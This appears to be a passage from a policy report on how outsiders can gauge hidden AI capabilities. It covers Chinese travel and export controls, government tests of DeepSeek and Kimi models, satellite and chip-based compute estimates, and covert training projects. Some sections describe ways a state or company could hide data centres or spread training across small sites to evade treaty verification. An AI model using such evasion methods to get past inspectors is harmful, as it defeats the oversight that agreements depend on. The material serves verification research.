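| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Yes |

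The closures began before the government proposed any limits on exporting models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes them to the need to make money. In July, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, in Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, suggested watching for companies that had always released their best model and suddenly stopped, as a sign of government pressure. Alibaba is a poor test because it had already closed flagship models for business reasons. It would be better evidence if DeepSeek or Moonshot closed theirs.

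Companies can also remove abilities before a release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the companies kept the original versions, testing the public ones would underestimate what the companies have in house.

### Keeping people in

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March and lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

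In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says that officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Its sources didn't know whether this applied to every family, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

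The authorities haven't confirmed any of these travel rules, and all the reports rely on unnamed people. The reports are plausible because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in the same way. New rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September, also cover possible threats to the country's industrial and technological security.

The Manus case is better documented. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), began in China. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, although Manus had moved to Singapore. The Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the investigation.

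Travel limits and the Manus order do little to stop a company from publishing. DeepSeek could put V4's weights online in April while some of its staff needed permission to attend a conference abroad. The limits help keep in China what researchers know but usually leave out of published papers, such as which experiments failed. They also make it harder for foreigners to pick up news in conversation, so outsiders may take longer to learn about unpublished work.

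Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the limits were unsurprising given the enormous salaries American companies were offering. But he joked that researchers who had returned to China might now be on "one way journeys". If ambitious engineers fear the same, some will leave early in their careers, before officials think them important enough to restrict.

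### Keeping results in

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the talks. Only one of them said officials had discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law.

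The central claim soon looked sound. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposal includes six bans and 17 licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

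A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models past it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max |
| World standing | Top ten in public rankings, on measures such as performance, use or safety | Unclear, because rankings disagree |

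Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for training more efficiently. The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

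ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. An automatic licence would probably not stop a release, but it could let the ministry learn of a model before the public does. The government might then know much more about its companies' hidden progress than foreigners do.

The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who put more weight on stopping the loss of core technology. The draft supports both explanations. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical systems, but licences for training methods would mainly protect China's competitive position. Webster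 had argued in August that the government was more likely to restrict open models because of cyber threats than because of domestic dissent, since it already watches online platforms closely.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. The whole set of controls looks like this:

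| Measure | What it keeps in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against US travel (2025) | People | Unnamed sources |
| Approval before travel (May 2026) | People | Unnamed sources |
| Approval for some relatives (September 2026) | People | Unnamed sources |
| Order to undo the Manus sale (April 2026) | A company and its technology | Official order |
| Registration of exports (October 2026) | Nothing directly, but it informs the government | Official, in force |
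| Licences and bans on AI exports | Weights and methods | Official draft |

### What procurement notices reveal about military work

The Chinese military buys much of its equipment through public notices, which foreign analysts collect. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET studied 343 AI contracts from 2020, drawn from about 66,000 purchasing records. The military was buying AI for tasks such as analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures and recognising targets. A later CSET study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 found that many suppliers were universities and private companies with no long history of defence work.

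Such notices can also show which models the military uses. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Units that ask for a model anyone can download probably don't have a much better secret one. But a secret programme wouldn't advertise for suppliers, so one could exist elsewhere in the military without appearing in the tenders.

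Papers in Chinese add technical detail, but their claims can be hard to check. In 2024 Reuters found a paper by researchers with links to the military who had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence. They said their system, ChatBIT, outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone was using the system.

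Analysts can't see classified contracts, and a procurement notice doesn't prove that the supplier delivered a working system. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work, also cut off foreign access to some of its collections. The proposed export ban on advanced AI agents used in defence shows that officials think such systems are worth protecting, but not whether the military has any.

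### Company claims against official tests

Published weights let other governments check a company's claims. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results showed the model performing as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that its performance was closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

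CAISI estimated each model's ability with a method from school testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

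Most of the difference came from a few tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs; unpublished) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; restricted set) | 63% | 46% |

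When CAISI repeated the GPQA-Diamond test on DeepSeek's V4, it got the same score as DeepSeek, so the company doesn't seem to have invented its results. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, two of which used private tasks. DeepSeek may have trained the model with the popular tests in mind or chosen to report its best results. Companies in other countries have the same incentives, and CAISI's comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek acted on them more than those companies do.

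CAISI isn't a neutral judge, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which limited its ability to pick tests that suited a conclusion.

British results are similar, with a somewhat smaller gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found V4 about five months behind on short hacking tasks. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that hadn't been among the best even when it was new. AISI warned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

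UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never took full control of a target in 41 software-hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a 32-step simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3 had outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability, so a model can be close to the frontier overall and still be well behind on one dangerous skill.

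These tests have found no clear case of a Chinese company understating what a released model can do. They would be unlikely to find one, because a company that wanted to hide an ability could remove it before release or keep the model private.

### Do Chinese companies show nearly everything?

The timing of releases supports the view that some Chinese companies release their best models soon after training them. Moonshot offered K3 to customers on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's weights within a week of the model's launch. Companies that have few chips and need attention, staff and customers would lose a lot by leaving a much better model unused. However, outsiders rarely know when a Chinese company finished training a model, so they can usually measure only the time from its launch to the release of its weights.

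By CAISI's estimate, a Chinese company would have needed an internal model about eight months of progress ahead of V4 to secretly match the American models on sale in April. A gap of that size isn't impossible, since Claude Mythos Preview was roughly six months of progress ahead of Anthropic's best public model that spring. But it would be surprising in a company with far less computing power, and no public evidence suggests that such a model existed.

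Until the summer of 2026, Chinese companies and the state were probably hiding little of what DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot could do. The three companies released V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, each the strongest Chinese or open model on some measure when it came out. This conclusion is inferred from incentives and release dates, because nobody has inspected Chinese companies' internal models as METR did at four American companies. Outsiders see only what the companies and the state choose to show of ByteDance's best models and classified military work, and the same was true of Alibaba's flagships for much of 2026. This may soon apply more widely, because the export rules let the government influence which weights and methods leave the country.

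If Chinese companies become more secretive, they will seem to fall further behind, because the measured gap includes the time they wait before release. If they start waiting six months to release a model instead of one, the measured gap grows by five months even though the real American lead hasn't changed. American officials could then wrongly conclude that limits on chip exports had slowed China down.

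### How American secrecy looks from Beijing

Chinese researchers face a harder problem, because the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that the gap with the United States might be growing. He noted that most large American models were closed, so China's success with open ones could give a false impression. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He thought that American companies used far more of their computing power for research on the next generation, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

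Mythos Preview made such worries more specific. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. Neither the authorities nor Zhou could test the model, so they had to judge it by Anthropic's description and by how the American government treated it. For a time the government barred foreigners from using it, which may have made Anthropic's claims more convincing in Beijing.

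Zhou's company sells cybersecurity, so he gains if the government takes the threat seriously. What Chinese intelligence agencies know or believe is not public, and their estimates could be much better or much worse than those of company founders.

Chinese companies may also have revealed more to an American rival than they meant to. In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude while distilling it, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic said the requests contained names, email addresses and company information.

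### Russia, the Gulf, South Korea and Europe

There is much less evidence about other countries, and most of it concerns what they have published. Russia's state-controlled bank Sber released the weights of a 702-billion-parameter version of its GigaChat model in November 2025, which suggests Russian civilian developers also see benefits in openness. Public evidence about Russian military AI comes largely from official boasts and from equipment recovered in Ukraine, which reveal little about work still in the laboratory.

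A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, has released several families of open-weight models, including Falcon. An Emirati university has published training data and code as well. There is no comparable public evidence of what state-linked companies in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia keep private.

Open weights can expose something a company hasn't mentioned, as happened in South Korea. The government was running a contest to develop a national model independent of foreign ones. In early January 2026, outside developers compared the weights of an entry from the internet company Naver with those of Qwen and found that the part that processes images was almost identical. Naver acknowledged using it, and the government dropped the company from the contest that month. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if Naver had kept its weights private.

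European developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Mistral disclosed little about its methods in the 2025 transparency index, although it releases the weights of many models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published the weights and training code of their Apertus model, along with the means to reconstruct its training data. Apertus was well behind the best models of the time, so its developers had no lead to lose by publishing these details.

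## What chips, power and money reveal to outsiders

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps in house, but they can often find the buildings where the developer could have trained it. Large data centres are visible from space, chip sales leave records, and listed companies report what they spend. Analysts use these traces to estimate how much computing power a group has, but they have to guess how the group uses it and how good its methods are.

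### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, permits and satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers can use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates the capacity of each unit, and calculates

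IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is what the computers and their networking can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment such as lighting. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each on one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

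Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value is usually between 71 and 140. The error can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

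Many sites are missing from the database, which Epoch estimates covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Analysts also disagree about sites they all know. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranked Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

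### Electricity, chip sales and spending

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 of them draw about 10 MW day and night, which a utility would notice. But the paper cites an estimate, probably too low, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are at least that size (70% confidence interval). Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power, so an electricity bill alone isn't enough to identify an AI site.

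A state could also avoid using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so, according to the paper, a state might be able to power a large site covertly.

Sales records help identify the owners of most AI chips, but they are much weaker evidence about smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, covered 2024 alone and ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

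Documented shipments account for only part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. At $25,000 per chip, that sum would buy only about 500 H100s.

Outsiders can also estimate computing capacity from company accounts. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two-thirds of it for servers and networks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025, which would pay for about 2.1 GW at that rate. If the true cost were 25% higher or lower, the same budget would pay for 1.7 to 2.8 GW. Accounts are less useful for estimating the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon,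 often on secret terms.

Hiring is weaker evidence, because a team of 200 researchers might have 10,000 chips or a million. Job advertisements and staff profiles are better for guessing what a company is working on. Two of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring might expose a secret project if several well-known specialists suddenly left public jobs, much as the absence of physics papers alerted Flerov to the American bomb project.

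### From power to capability

To get from chips to training compute, analysts multiply four numbers: how many chips the developer used, the top speed of each, the share of that speed it achieved, and the length of the training run. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, the total is

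25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

This matches Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, though Epoch may have relied on the same leak. Without a leak, outsiders have to start with what they can learn about the data center. The table below does this for Google's Omaha site, using the power and chip estimates in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and the same assumptions about speed and time as for GPT-4.

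| Step | Estimate for Omaha | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment and permits to power | 237 MW | Usually a factor of up to 1.4 |
| Power to chips | 199,000 H100-equivalents | The type and age of the chips |
| Chips to training compute | About 10^27 operations, if the whole site trained one model | How much of the site Google uses for training, and for how long |
| Training compute to capability | No reliable figure | The quality of the methods and data |

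New chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from a year earlier, so an analyst who estimates computing capacity from electric power will be off by about that factor if they misjudge the chips' age by one year. Epoch expects electric power at Omaha to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, but computing capacity to grow to four and a half times its current level.

The third step is much less certain. Epoch calls it "speculative" that Google DeepMind uses the site at all. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. If Google used only 5% of the site for a training run of the same length, the run would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, one-twentieth of the estimate in the table, but a satellite image would look the same.

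Even a correct figure for training compute is a poor guide to capability. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but Epoch estimates that it took only three times as many operations to train, about 6.6 × 10^25.

### When pretraining stopped growing

GPT-5 also shows how observers can draw the wrong conclusion from a reasonable estimate. Each earlier GPT model had needed roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend. But according to Epoch, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model released before it.

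By then, OpenAI had moved its effort from pretraining to later training, which taught models to reason and at first cost far less for a similar gain. Someone who judged models by the size of their pretraining would have expected GPT-5 to be a step backwards. Journalists had also been writing for months that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile improvements.

Chip counts helped outsiders understand why OpenAI might postpone a huge training run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. He thought tying up about half of the company's chips for three months would have been irresponsible. But outsiders couldn't see how much OpenAI's models were improving through reasoning.

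xAI's Grok 4 misled observers in the other direction. It had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Outsiders didn't even agree on the size of xAI's largest run, with estimates ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

The headlines were also wrong about the longer term. The loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 showed its pretraining improving much faster from February of that year.

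### A lead in methods

Suppose two groups each have 100,000 H100s and the same electricity bill, but one is a year ahead in methods it hasn't published. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a published estimate that pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the leader can train models as if it had 300,000 chips. If methods become six times as efficient each year, it has the equivalent of 600,000.

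| Lead in unpublished methods | Equivalent compute if efficiency triples each year | Equivalent compute if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |

To match a one-year lead with hardware, the other group would need another 200,000 chips at the lower rate, or 500,000 at the higher rate. By Epoch's model, these would cost about $10 billion and $25 billion. Satellites would show that construction but not the leader's advantage. At the lower rate, even a lead of less than four months has a larger effect than the usual error in Epoch's power estimates.

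A full year's lead is probably rare, since staff move between companies and rivals rediscover methods. The yearly rate also combines many improvements, some of them public, so a company with a few good secrets would gain less. Even so, firms that agreed to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, couldn't rely on satellites to check each other's speed, because a firm could cheat by improving its methods without adding chips.

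### How large a secret project could be

Researchers who study AI treaties ask whether a state could hide a whole data centre. In a test reported in *How to Catch a GPU*, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

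These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, according to the paper, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. The 10 MW limit also comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also check the records of companies that supply other specialised parts, and check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

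A group could instead spread its chips over many small sites. Rahman models sites with 16 chips each, connected by ordinary broadband. Each site or small group of sites trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites share and average their changes. This needs far less communication than normal training, but the copies drift apart, which wastes some of the work. Small sites also can't hold a very large model, so the group has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. To account for both problems, the last column below gives the compute that one efficient data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

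| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one efficient data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A group could therefore exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations cheaply, but the equivalent of GPT-4's compute would cost billions of dollars. The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind used less than a hundredth of GPT-5's compute. In the model, training can take up to two years, which would give informers and inspectors plenty of time to expose it. Rahman considers whistleblower programmes and chip tracking among the best defences but doesn't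 estimate the chance of getting caught.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives probabilities in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to restrict AI. The group expects the two countries to be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as a reader quotes it under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the deal competently. Under those assumptions, the supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than seven times Epoch's estimate for the Omaha site.

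That figure doesn't account for the chance of later detection. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10%. Because this estimate combines two chances, it doesn't show how likely the project is to be found. For example, a 40% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of winning if hidden would give a combined chance of 8%. The team's numbers are judgements about an imagined future, and its members had different intuitions about them.

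Other work gives no probabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 ways to check compliance by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an idea for evading treaties and says nobody had seriously investigated how detectable it would be.

### Hiding a facility and hiding a capability

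A company that wants to hide a model's capabilities can train it in a publicly known data centre, among its ordinary work. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had computing power equal to about a million H100 chips. Five percent of that capacity, running at a third of its top speed, could do about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 95 days, four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. If the chips would otherwise have been serving customers or running experiments, the site's power use would barely change. The Soviet Union similarly hid biological weapons work inside an organisation that made ordinary medicines.

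Small or tightly compartmented teams can also hide their progress more easily, as can groups that don't need customers for their best model. Progress from ideas leaves fewer physical traces than progress from scale. It also reduces the number of chips a secret project needs, which makes a hidden site more practical.

Few groups have all of these advantages. A small laboratory with good ideas may lack the chips to test them on a large model, while a laboratory with a million chips usually needs customers or investors to pay for the chips. States, and companies with large profits from other businesses, are therefore probably best placed to hide a large lead, because they can afford to use a model without selling it.

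A data centre becomes harder to hide as it grows, and once outsiders have found it they can watch it for years. Wider use of a model also makes its capabilities harder to hide, but what outsiders learn about them may be out of date within months, because the company can train a better model on the same chips.
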